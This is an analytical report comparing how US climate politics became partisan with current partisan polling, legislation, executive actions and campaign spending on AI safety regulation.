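Republicans' trust in scientists has fallen, but the parties are even further apart on whether human activity is the main cause of rising temperatures. According to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, 90% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans said in March 2026 that it was, compared with 72% and 52% in 2001. Scientists also championed protecting the ozone layer and securing Soviet nuclear weapons, and both causes kept bipartisan support for many years. Climate change probably divided the parties because cutting emissions threatened large industries that already leaned Republican, while leading Democrats adopted the cause as their own. Environmentalists' choices may have deepened the division, but there is little evidence that different choices could have prevented it.

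### How a cause settles in one party

The division often starts with elite cues, when well-known politicians of one party adopt or attack a cause. Voters may react against the other party's leaders as well as follow their own, so a Republican who knows little about a proposal may distrust it because a prominent Democrat wants it.

Interest groups make it risky for politicians to change their minds. A Republican whose donors and activists all oppose a measure risks losing his next primary if he votes for it. Groups that dispute the mainstream experts supply him with arguments, so he can oppose the measure without seeming to reject science.

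Campaigners meanwhile form alliances with groups that work on other issues. Supporting the cause may then seem to require agreeing with those groups on abortion or taxes, which puts off people who care only about the original issue. As the cause's remaining supporters in the other party retire, lose elections, switch parties or change their minds, the movement relies even more on its main ally.

These steps need not happen in this order, and each makes the others more likely, so it is hard to tell which of them started a division.

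### Congress divided before the voters

The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental campaign group, has scored members of Congress on their environmental votes since about 1970. *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* (Karol, 2018) found that Democrats scored higher from the start, but the gap was modest and most members had mixed records. A member's party has mattered more and more to these scores since the late 1970s. In 2016, House Republicans cast pro-environmental votes 5% of the time and Democrats 94%, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Partisan Divide in Congress Wider Than Ever on Environmental Issues*. For 2025, the league gave 118 Democrats perfect scores across 66 votes (Cama, 2026, *Greens look to midterms with congressional scorecard*).

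The league chooses which votes to count, and it has endorsed every Democratic presidential nominee since 1980. Its scores may therefore exaggerate how far apart the parties are, but that can hardly explain all of the change since 1970.

Part of the change came from the South's move to the Republicans. Southerners made up 16% of Republicans in Congress in 1971–72 and 45% in 2015–16, and the party gained oil-producing districts in the process. To see how much this mattered, Karol looked at states with one senator from each party. The two senators were about as far apart on the environment as Democratic and Republican senators in general, so geography cannot be the main explanation.

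Voters divided over climate change later. The table shows the percentage in each party who told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. The figures up to 2016 come from *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016).

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 48 | 52 | 4 |
| 2001 | 49 | 61 | 12 |
| 2008 | 42 | 76 | 34 |
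| 2010 | 29 | 70 | 41 |
| 2016 | 41 | 75 | 34 |
| 2026 | 28 | 82 | 54 |

Until 2001 the gap grew because Democrats became more convinced about climate change, while Republicans' views hardly changed. Belief fell most sharply among Republicans between 2008 and 2010, when Barack Obama took office and Congress considered a bill to limit emissions. It also fell among Democrats in those two years, so the recession may have distracted both parties' supporters.

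The public as a whole changed much less than either party. In 2001, 61% of Americans blamed human activity for warming, and 64% did in 2026. These polls cannot show how much of the widening gap came from partisan sorting and how much from people changing their minds.

### Where the money went

Energy companies favoured Republicans only modestly in 1990, when Karol reports that oil and gas donors gave the party 62% of their money and coal donors gave it 59%. Banks and defence contractors gave slightly more to Democrats, who had controlled the House for decades. Energy donors have since moved overwhelmingly to the Republicans. Environmental groups were already giving almost entirely to Democrats by the early 1990s. Donors often reward politicians who already agree with them, so the donations may be as much a result of the division between the parties as a cause of it.

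Dunlap and colleagues describe how, in 2009, Americans for Prosperity, a group funded by the oil billionaires Charles and David Koch, helped turn the anger of the conservative Tea Party movement against the climate bill. The bill passed the House but died in the Senate in 2010. More than one in six House Democrats voted against it, many of them from places that depended on coal or heavy industry. Economic interests evidently still divided the Democrats while Republicans were nearly united.

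### Could environmentalists have avoided it?

Jeffrey Heninger argues in his report *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* that the division was avoidable. He summarises part of the report in *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* (AI Impacts), where he points out that the gap between the parties on the environment had closed by the end of the 1980s. The Republican Party already favoured small government and light regulation then, so he thinks those principles cannot explain why it turned against environmentalism in the 1990s. He looks instead at the alliances that particular people made.

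Environmentalists and climate scientists allied with Democrats in Congress, especially Al Gore. Gore had studied under Roger Revelle, an early researcher on global warming, and led House hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research. Fossil fuel companies formed another alliance with conservative think tanks. Companies founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose climate policy, and it spent tens of millions of dollars before disbanding in 2001.

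Heninger also blames two badly designed proposals. In 1993, President Bill Clinton and Vice President Gore proposed a tax on energy that would have applied even to nuclear and hydroelectric power, which emit almost no carbon dioxide. The proposal failed, and Republicans won the House the next year. In 1997, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound rich countries but not developing ones. Gore then helped negotiate such a treaty, the Kyoto Protocol. Clinton signed it but never asked the Senate to approve it.

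The movement also turned in the late 1980s from local problems to the climate, a global problem that national politicians argue about. Its earlier campaigns, such as those against smog in Los Angeles and for cleaner rivers, dealt with problems that can unite neighbours who vote differently. Heninger adds that environmental groups suffered from mission creep, adopting their allies' goals on issues such as gender equality. Fewer people agree with a group about both the climate and gender than about the climate alone.

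Environmental groups took sides earlier than Heninger suggests. Heninger describes the Sierra Club, one of the largest, as having mostly stayed above party politics until it endorsed Clinton in 1992. But Karol found that it had endorsed Walter Mondale against Reagan in 1984, and the League of Conservation Voters had endorsed Jimmy Carter in 1980. The groups took sides partly because Reagan had by then sided against them, allying himself with westerners who wanted fewer limits on developing public land.

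*A Review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan*, posted on the forum LessWrong, finds very little support for the claim that congressional Republicans were open to an alliance in the early 1990s. It criticizes Heninger for writing as if the movement "could've magicked up a Republican Al Gore". It also notes that Heninger admits it is unclear how far environmental groups had embraced social justice when the division began. Mission creep may therefore have kept Republicans away later without causing the initial division.

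The review suggests that environmentalists and fossil fuel companies were bound to clash once politicians proposed policies that would seriously hurt the companies' profits, which first happened in the 1990s. This explains the timing at least as well as Heninger's alliances do. But environmentalists still had prominent Republicans to work with. In the 2000s, John McCain co-sponsored a bill to cap emissions nationally and Arnold Schwarzenegger introduced a cap in California, though neither could bring his party along.

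### The George C. Marshall Institute

Three physicists, Frederick Seitz, Robert Jastrow and William Nierenberg, founded the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984. Its stated purpose was to assess scientific questions that affected public policy, according to DeSmog's *George C. Marshall Institute (GMI)*. In practice it defended the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), as did Seitz's committee of scientists. bleu255's *1985 book "How to Make Nuclear Weapons Obsolete" by Robert Jastrow* describes how the institute distributed reports and films and held training seminars. In 1986, when public television stations were preparing a programme on SDI, the institute's directors reminded them of a federal rule that required broadcasters to air differing views.

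The institute took up climate change in 1989, as the Cold War was ending. It attributed warming to the sun and continued to after leading climate scientists had rejected the idea, according to LitCharts' *George C. Marshall Institute*, a summary of Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's 2010 book *Merchants of Doubt*. Oreskes and Conway argue that the founders were committed anticommunists who came to see environmental regulation as a new threat to economic freedom. In their account, a small group of eminent physicists approached both issues the same way, insisting that experts still disagreed and asking journalists to give both sides equal weight.

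On the available figures, ideology explains the institute's turn to climate better than money does. Greenpeace's *Koch Industries Climate Denial Front Group* reports that the Koch foundations gave the institute $662,409 between 1997 and 2017. That is only about $32,000 a year, and the funding began eight years after the institute took up the subject. Other donors, including oil companies, may have mattered more.

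The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula doubt that such campaigns changed many voters' minds. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, they write that there is "relatively little evidence" that misinformation directly reached the public or influenced it much. The timing partly supports them. Until 1996 the Marshall Institute was nearly the only conservative think tank publishing regularly against climate science, and by then Republicans had already defeated the energy tax and won Congress.

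But the institute could have influenced politicians without reaching voters. After 1994, the new Republican majority invited about as many sceptics as mainstream climate scientists to its hearings, and newspapers began to quote the sceptics more. Congress gave the sceptics a much larger audience than they could have found alone. Heninger says he cannot tell whether the think tanks persuaded Republican politicians or the politicians encouraged the think tanks.

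The institute closed in September 2015. According to InfluenceWatch, the institute lost funding because of its position on climate change. Its defence research went to another Washington think tank, and many of its climate sceptics regrouped as the CO2 Coalition.

### Did Republicans react against Democrats?

Merkley and Stecula think Republican voters paid more attention to what Democratic leaders were saying. *Party Cues in the News* (2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls with an analysis of news coverage between 1986 and 2014. According to Big Think, Republicans became more sceptical after Democrats spoke up for climate science more often, but changes in opinion did not predict how often Democrats would speak. An experiment with about 3,000 Americans also found that politicians' messages could make some people more sceptical.

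If they are right, Gore may have put Republicans off by telling them something true. But Democratic leaders probably speak about the climate most when promoting a bill, which is also when the bill's opponents campaign hardest. The polls and news coverage alone cannot rule out that these opponents also helped persuade Republicans.

Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared climate change and evolution, two subjects on which scientists agree. Conservatives who followed the news closely were more likely to doubt climate change, but following the news made no difference to their views on evolution. Political messages would produce that contrast, whether conservatives were following their own leaders or reacting against Democrats, but a general dislike of science would not.

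### Why the ozone layer stayed bipartisan

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects the earth from ultraviolet light. The industry attacked the theory much as fossil fuel companies later attacked climate science. An executive at DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told senators that the theory was "purely speculative".

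American consumers responded anyway, cutting their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half before the government banned most uses of CFCs in them in 1978 (Sunstein, 2007, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*). Few people needed a spray can, so it was easy to give up, and skin cancer was a danger they could readily imagine.

Reagan's administration was at first sceptical about further limits on CFCs. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and by 1986 American companies were making progress on substitutes. That September a coalition of about 500 companies that made or used CFCs accepted international controls. Sunstein says the reasons are unclear, but thinks the companies probably worried about their reputations and hoped to beat foreign rivals in the market for substitutes.

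Some of Reagan's officials still resisted. According to Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, they claimed that people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses. The Senate had voted 80 to 2 for strong action, and the president's economic advisers calculated that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost. Reagan sided with Benedick. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and the Senate approved it unanimously the next year.

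Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, partly credits the ozone campaign's restraint. He told his delegation never to exaggerate the science, and he recalls that environmental groups generally avoided predicting an apocalypse. He thinks some of them became too alarmist about the climate after the hot summer of 1988, which provoked industry. But in 1985 American officials stressed that ozone levels might suddenly collapse, and Europeans accused them of "scare-mongering". American companies dropped their opposition the next year anyway, so having substitutes to sell probably mattered more than tone.

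The ozone treaty also had counter-experts. More than ten years after it took effect, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Doomsday Déjà vu* called the treaty "a cautionary tale" and disputed that it had achieved its goals at little cost. By then companies had replaced most CFCs and had little reason to fund a fight to bring them back. Counter-experts seem to have little influence without a powerful group that wants to use their arguments.

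Ozone depletion also casts doubt on Heninger's point about local issues. It was as global as climate change and less visible than smog, yet the parties agreed about it.

### Nunn-Lugar

In late 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up, and nobody could be sure who would control its nuclear weapons. Ashton Carter, the physicist who had assessed SDI for Congress, led a Harvard study of the danger. Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, used its findings to persuade other senators that the United States should pay to secure and dismantle the weapons.

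Earlier that autumn, Nunn and another Democrat, Les Aspin, had proposed letting the Pentagon spend $1 billion on aid, including food and medicine, but they dropped the plan when colleagues objected to spending so much abroad during a recession. Nunn's new proposal with Lugar was smaller and concentrated on weapons. The Senate passed it by 86 votes to 8 in November, and the final law allowed $400 million from the existing defence budget. Lugar's support surely helped, but Nunn had also changed the plan, so we cannot tell from the vote how much difference a Republican sponsor made.

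The programme lasted more than twenty years, under presidents of both parties. It deactivated more than 7,600 warheads and helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up the weapons they had inherited. Some House Republicans disliked paying Russia and for a time blocked money for a plant to destroy chemical weapons. But no large American industry stood to lose from it, and American contractors did much of the work. The programme's work in Russia wound down after Moscow declined to renew the agreement in its old form, not because either American party had turned against it.

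### What made the difference

| | Climate change | Ozone layer | Nunn-Lugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to Americans | High, and spread across the economy | Low | $400 million at first |
| Affected industries | Mostly opposed | Accepted controls from 1986 | Contractors gained work |
| Leading sponsors | Mainly Democrats | Reagan's administration and both parties in Congress | A senator from each party |
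| Time from warning to policy | Decades | 13 years to a treaty | Months |

How quickly a dispute was settled explains the least, because scientists and companies argued about ozone for more than a decade without the parties dividing. Sponsors from both parties clearly help, but bipartisan sponsorship may be partly a result of low cost, since politicians find it easier to support a measure that costs little and has no powerful opponents.

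Sunstein puts the most weight on cost. Influential estimates suggested that Kyoto would cost the United States far more than the country would gain, while the Montreal Protocol would have been worth following even if no other country had joined. The environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw, responding to Sunstein, objected that climate change and ozone depletion differ too much to compare this way and that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable. His second objection matters less here, because even an unreliable estimate can influence senators. But cost cannot fully explain the party divide. All 95 senators who voted in 1997 rejected the terms that Kyoto later contained, yet only one party went on to doubt the science.

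A 2022 vote is a better comparison because it was about the climate itself. The Senate approved an amendment to the Montreal Protocol that limits hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but strongly warm the planet. American manufacturers wanted the amendment because they already made alternatives. It passed 69 to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour. Evidently, Republicans would still vote for a climate measure when the affected industry asked them to.

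### Other countries, and progress without agreement

Climate change does not have to divide left and right deeply, even in a polarized country. AI Impacts cites a 2021 Pew survey of 17 wealthy countries, in which seven, including Britain, France and South Korea, had no significant gap between left and right. The American gap was almost twice as large as any other. South Koreans were not significantly divided over the climate even though they see strong conflict between their parties.

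This is good evidence against the idea that only the left can care about the climate. It also fits an explanation based on elite cues, because conservative leaders abroad were giving different cues. It is weaker evidence that American environmentalists could have got the same result. The United States produces far more oil and gas than the seven countries without a gap, and the survey measured people's willingness to change how they lived and worked, not their belief in the science or support for regulation. Agreement abroad also may not last, since Britain's Conservatives promised in October 2025 to repeal the country's main climate law.

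The division has not stopped American climate policy altogether. In 2022 Democrats passed the largest climate law in the country's history without any Republican votes. A movement firmly backed by one party can win a great deal when that party controls Congress and the White House. Many Democrats had opposed the 2009 climate bill, so environmentalists gained from the party's growing unity.

Climate advocates could not protect the policies they had won. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that Donald Trump's second administration quickly reversed both Biden-era and older climate policies. It also cites a March 2026 Pew poll in which 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted the government to do more.

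Economic interests have proved harder to reverse in some places. By the early 2020s, four solidly Republican states (Iowa, Kansas, Oklahoma and Texas) had 38% of the country's clean power capacity. These states have plenty of wind and sun, and companies there could make money from both whether or not people agreed about climate change.

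## Do American voters and lawmakers divide by party over AI safety?

Democrats and Republicans are 54 points apart on whether the effects of global warming have begun, but they are much closer on AI. In late 2026, majorities of both parties think AI is developing too fast, and majorities of both have said in polls over the past two years that they want safety rules for it. Republicans were the more worried party in 2023, but Democrats clearly are now. Members of Congress have not split neatly by party. The Trump administration has opposed regulation but has also forced a company to withdraw its most advanced models.

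### Democrats have become more worried

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2021, 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, and the share of Republicans was about 15 points higher, according to Tech Brew (2025). *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that the gap had closed by June 2025, based on a survey of 5,023 adults. It counts independents who lean towards a party as members of that party.

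Democrats grew more worried about AI while Republicans grew less worried, which closed the gap between the parties on this question. Judged by this question alone, AI seems to have become less partisan, but answers to other questions suggest that Democrats have since become the more worried party. The table gives each party's percentages.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI, 2023 and 2025 | 46, then 51 | 59, then 50 |
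| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, 2024 and 2026 | 54, then 74 | 70, then 61 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, 2024 and 2026 | 59, then 65 | 60, then 53 |
| Concerned that AI could end the human race, 2023 and 2026 (liberals and conservatives) | 42, then 61 | 45, then 44 |

The two questions about confidence come from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. Between 2024 and 2026, Democrats became more skeptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, very probably because Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president. People who distrust a president tend to doubt his ability to regulate anything. In March 2025, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI, while only 36% trusted the United States to do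 so.

The change of president explains the answers about companies less well, since the same companies were developing AI under both presidents. Democrats may have come to distrust them as some company leaders grew closer to Trump. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Republicans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly also fell, from 41% to 35% in a year. This was the largest fall in any political group, though Republicans remain the most trusting.

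The last question in the table is closest to what the AI safety movement worries about. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI might wipe out humanity, and liberals and conservatives gave much the same answers. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports a more recent gap of 17 points, though conservatives' worry hardly changed.

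Some of these changes could come from people switching parties, as in Fiorina's imaginary electorate. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), which surveyed 3,488 people in June 2026, found that 52% of all adults were more concerned than excited, the same share as in 2023. If worried Republicans had become Democrats, the Democrats' figure would have risen and the Republicans' fallen while the total stayed the same. That is roughly what happened between 2023 and 2025, but the figures would look the same if some Democrats had become worried and as many Republicans had stopped worrying. Switching is a poorer explanation for the answers about human extinction, because liberals became much more worried and conservatives did not become less worried.

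### How far apart are the parties on safety rules?

The parties differ less in their support for particular AI rules than in their concern about AI. The next table gives answers from 2026, except for the question about keeping safety rules, which Gallup asked in 2025.

| What people said | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are very serious | 53 | 29 | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast | 76 | 54 | 22 |
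| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 80 | 58 | 22 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 69 | 54 | 15 |
| Support a formal government review of AI models | 76 | 64 | 12 |
| Keep AI safety and data security rules even if development slows | 88 | 79 | 9 |
| Want guardrails for AI | 82 | 77 | 5 |

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the figures on speed, which come from an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. Respondents could say AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. Very few chose "too slowly", so most Republicans who disagreed with the majority thought the pace was about right. The question about how serious the risks are comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reports a poll taken the same month.

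Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,320 adults in June and July whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to say "too little", but only 9% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats said "too much". Most of the Republicans who did not want more regulation thought the government had done about the right amount, perhaps because their own party was in office. The share of Republicans who wanted more regulation rose from 53% in the spring to 58%, though a change that small could be chance.

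Two of the questions about rules come from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation and has an interest in showing that regulation is popular. According to the Miami Herald, the institute asked 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June about a formal review process for AI models. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) describes the institute's report on guardrails. People with quite different rules in mind can all favour "guardrails", because the word is vague.

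Support for safety in the abstract is poor evidence that people will support a law. In 1985 nearly all Republicans and Democrats told a pollster that the government should defend Americans against Soviet missiles, yet they divided over Star Wars. A question that includes a tradeoff is a better test. Gallup asked people to choose between keeping safety rules and developing AI as quickly as possible, and large majorities of both parties chose the rules.

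The September 2026 poll in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also mentioned a drawback. It found that 86% of adults supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. These figures cover the whole public, but they limit how far apart the parties can be. Republicans usually make up at least a quarter of American adults, so even if every opponent had been a Republican, little more than a third of Republicans would have been opposed.

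In the same poll, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when people had to choose, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents harming it. Many people who want safety rules may therefore be thinking of fraud or weapons, and an advocate who talks only about machines escaping control would be addressing the main worry of the smaller group.

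The parties share some goals for AI regulation but differ on others. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that Democrats cared more about limiting environmental harm, while Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with countries such as China.

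When Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 voters in May, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans wanted to prioritize protecting the public interest. But six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. Most Republican voters would initially oppose an advocate's call for an international treaty, even though many of them want stricter rules at home.

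Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of the people who identified with a party thought their own side would do better. An April Fox News (2026) poll of 1,001 voters seemed to differ, with 51% preferring the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. But nearly all of those voters chose a party, so the poll probably reflected general party loyalty more than views about AI.

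### Have party leaders changed voters' minds?

Voters' answers about the speed of AI may already reflect what political leaders say about it. In a poll at the end of May and the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of five points. In late September, AP-NORC found a gap of 22 points. Between the two polls, some leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown, and Trump rejected the idea, saying that China would gain an advantage. Republicans who heard him may have decided that the pace was fine.

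The comparison is weak evidence because the two polls used different samples and wording. YouGov found in June that 28% of Republicans thought the pace was about right. The explanation would be more convincing if YouGov repeated the question and found a much higher figure.

In December 2025, the progressive campaign group Demand Progress (2025) told 747 Democrats that a bill to stop states from regulating AI was "primarily being proposed by Donald Trump and some Republicans in Congress". It then asked whether Democratic leaders should support the bill, and 71% said the leaders should oppose it. The poll doesn't show how Trump's name affected the answers, because the group asked nobody the question without it. An experiment would leave the name out for a random half of the sample. It would also include Republicans, whose views on state laws Trump is more likely to change.

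Opinions on who should regulate AI are weak enough for a party cue to change them. In Annenberg's spring survey of 1,330 adults, only 15% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans wanted state governments to take the lead. Most of the rest preferred the federal government, but 28% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were not sure. The low support for state leadership is awkward for campaigners who defend state laws, although a person can want the federal government to lead and still want states to act while it does nothing.

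### Congress and the states

The main dispute in Congress has been whether federal law should override, or preempt, state AI laws. In May 2025 House Republicans passed a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The margin overstates how much senators agreed. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had pushed for the moratorium and tried to save it by negotiating a shorter version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. When she abandoned their compromise, the moratorium was certain to fail, and Cruz joined the vote to remove it. The vote is good evidence that Republican senators would not unite behind this form of preemption, but it doesn't show that 99 senators liked state AI laws.

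Republican leaders in the House tried again that autumn, by attempting to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, and failed again. Some of the strongest objections came from their own party. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, called preemption a subsidy to big technology companies.

Senators from different parties have also sponsored safety bills together. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill requiring developers of the most advanced models to put them through an Energy Department testing programme before release. This goes further than anything the states have passed. But two senators can introduce a bill whatever their colleagues think, so joint sponsorship is much weaker evidence of agreement than a vote.

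California, New York and Illinois have passed the main state laws on advanced AI. All three make the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, was the first to add yearly independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Democrats controlled the legislature and governor's office in all three states, which could suggest that regulating advanced AI is a Democratic policy.

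New York's vote is evidence against that conclusion. The state Senate first passed its bill almost unanimously in June 2025, so most of its Republicans must have voted for it. Democrats in California and Illinois have large enough majorities to pass a law without any Republican votes, so the laws passed there are weak evidence of what Republicans wanted. A similar law in a Republican-controlled state would be much better evidence that both parties accept such laws.

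Democrats have not been united either. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on advanced AI that Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress had opposed. He signed a milder bill the next year.

### The Trump administration

On the first day of his second term, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. A few days later he told agencies to remove policies that hindered American leadership in AI. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

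The Trump administration never entirely gave up testing AI models. Its July 2025 AI plan called for the government to evaluate advanced models for national security risks, such as helping someone build a weapon. But the administration remained hostile to state regulation. After Congress refused to override state AI laws, Trump signed an order in December 2025 creating a Justice Department team to challenge them in court.

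The Miami Herald reported that on 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to submit their models voluntarily for a review of security risks. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explained in October that the government sought access up to 30 days before a model's release and that the order, by its own terms, created no licensing requirement.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of a new model at the government's request. Lawfare called the result, in practice, a licensing system.

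A Republican administration that had mocked worries about safety was now deciding, without a law from Congress, whether companies could offer their best models. No Democratic president had gone that far. The administration may have acted partly to punish Anthropic, which was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, but that does not explain why officials asked OpenAI to hold back too.

A simpler explanation is that the administration objects to slowing AI down more than it objects to controlling it. A president who sees AI as a race with China has good reason to want American companies to build quickly, and to want a say over who can use what they build. In September, Trump rejected a slowdown, which fits this explanation. Many in the AI safety movement want developers to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, and a government review for security risks could become a step towards that.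 It could also remain a way for officials to favour some companies over others, particularly if they do not publish the rules.

Republican voters seem ready to accept such reviews. In an Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute poll taken a week after Trump's order, 64% of Republicans supported a formal review process. The institute did not ask the question before the order, so the poll cannot show whether Trump had persuaded them.

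### Factions within the parties

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) divides the people who influence AI politics into six groups, several of which cross party lines. One group, which Gage calls the "Tech Right", includes the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. They expect AI to bring abundance, argue that regulation protects established companies and helps China, and want a single federal law to replace state ones. The label is a little misleading, since the group supports friendly Democrats as well as Republicans.

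The populists in Trump's movement distrust the same companies. Hawley and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, are the best-known examples. Bannon opposed preemption in 2025, while David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, pressed for it. The president has mostly sided with the investors, but the Senate's vote on the moratorium showed how much trouble the populists could cause him.

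Data centres have brought these populists closest to the left. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to building one nearby rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 57% to 69% among Democrats. Most people in the second survey had also taken the first, so the change was not due to a different sample. In November 2026, voters in ten states decided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

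These votes are only indirect evidence of how voters see AI safety. A Republican in Ohio may vote against a data centre because he worries about his electricity bill or the view from his house, and have no opinion on whether developers should test their models. But he has already voted against the AI industry, so a party leader may find it harder to win him over to the industry's side.

On the Democratic side, the safety advocates want both parties to support binding rules for the companies that build the most advanced models. Gage distinguishes these advocates from a newer group, the "AI Populists", whose supporters include teachers' unions, technology workers and Democratic donors. The populists are concerned more with who controls AI than with the technology itself. They want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry, so they see partisan division as useful.

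Civil rights groups are usually more concerned with AI systems that treat people unfairly, for example in hiring or policing, and this could affect how partisan AI safety becomes. Clearer Thinking, a group that studies how people reason, found that politics had no significant effect on people's overall concern about AI, though conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. A law that combines testing for dangerous capabilities with rules on discrimination would please more Democrats but might lose some Republican support.

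These alliances are still loose. A union member and a safety researcher can both want AI companies regulated but may disagree about whether the first law should protect jobs or prevent a catastrophe. Republicans who want checks on AI have to choose between helping Democrats pass a bill and supporting a president who rejects a slowdown.

### How much sorting has occurred?

Voters have begun to divide by party over how much they worry about AI, but much less over what the government should require. The 22-point gap on speed is wider than the gap on global warming was in 2001 but narrower than it was in 2008. The comparison is rough because one question is about an opinion on pace and the other is about a fact. The parties' supporters took more than a decade to divide deeply over the climate, and they could still stay fairly close on AI, but the differences in worry opened within about three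 years.

Politicians usually divide before voters do, so votes in Congress should give the earliest warning. A party-line vote on preemption would be ambiguous, since a Republican can favour a single national rule and still want it to be strict. The clearest sign would be a vote on a bill that requires testing before release and imposes real costs on developers. If Hawley and a few other Republicans were the only members of their party to support it, legislators would have divided by party, even if most Republican voters still supported it in polls. Democrats will control the House from January 2027 and can hold such votes.

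Among voters, the best early sign of a party split would be a sharp rise, from 9%, in the share of Republicans who think the government has done too much to regulate AI. If that happened while Trump was president, it would mean that they were turning against regulation itself. A fall in the share who answer "too little" would be weaker evidence, because it could just reflect approval of what Trump is doing. The rise in "too much" answers would probably appear first among Republicans who follow politics closely, as doubts about climate change did. Another early sign would be a fall, from 39%, in the share of adults who trust neither party on AI, with Democrats and Republicans each moving towards their own side.

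## Is election money tying AI safety to one party?

Election money is pulling AI safety towards the Democrats, though the Trump administration's attacks on the movement are probably having a larger effect. Voters have not settled on a party they trust with AI, but donors spent about $80 million in 2026 to influence which politicians will regulate it. The largest network backing AI safety ran separate committees for Democrats and Republicans. Excluding one Democratic primary in Manhattan, it spent twice as much in Republican contests as in Democratic ones. But most of the Republicans it backed in close races lost, and newer groups that favour regulation campaigned almost entirely against Republicans.

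### How the two networks work

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from technology investors and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife gave another $25 million. The network wants light regulation and one federal law that overrides state laws. It spends through three super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Think Big works in Democratic contests, American Mission works in Republican ones, and the newer Building the Future promotes data centres. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the method to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that built a large fund, punished candidates who favoured regulation and rewarded allies in both parties.

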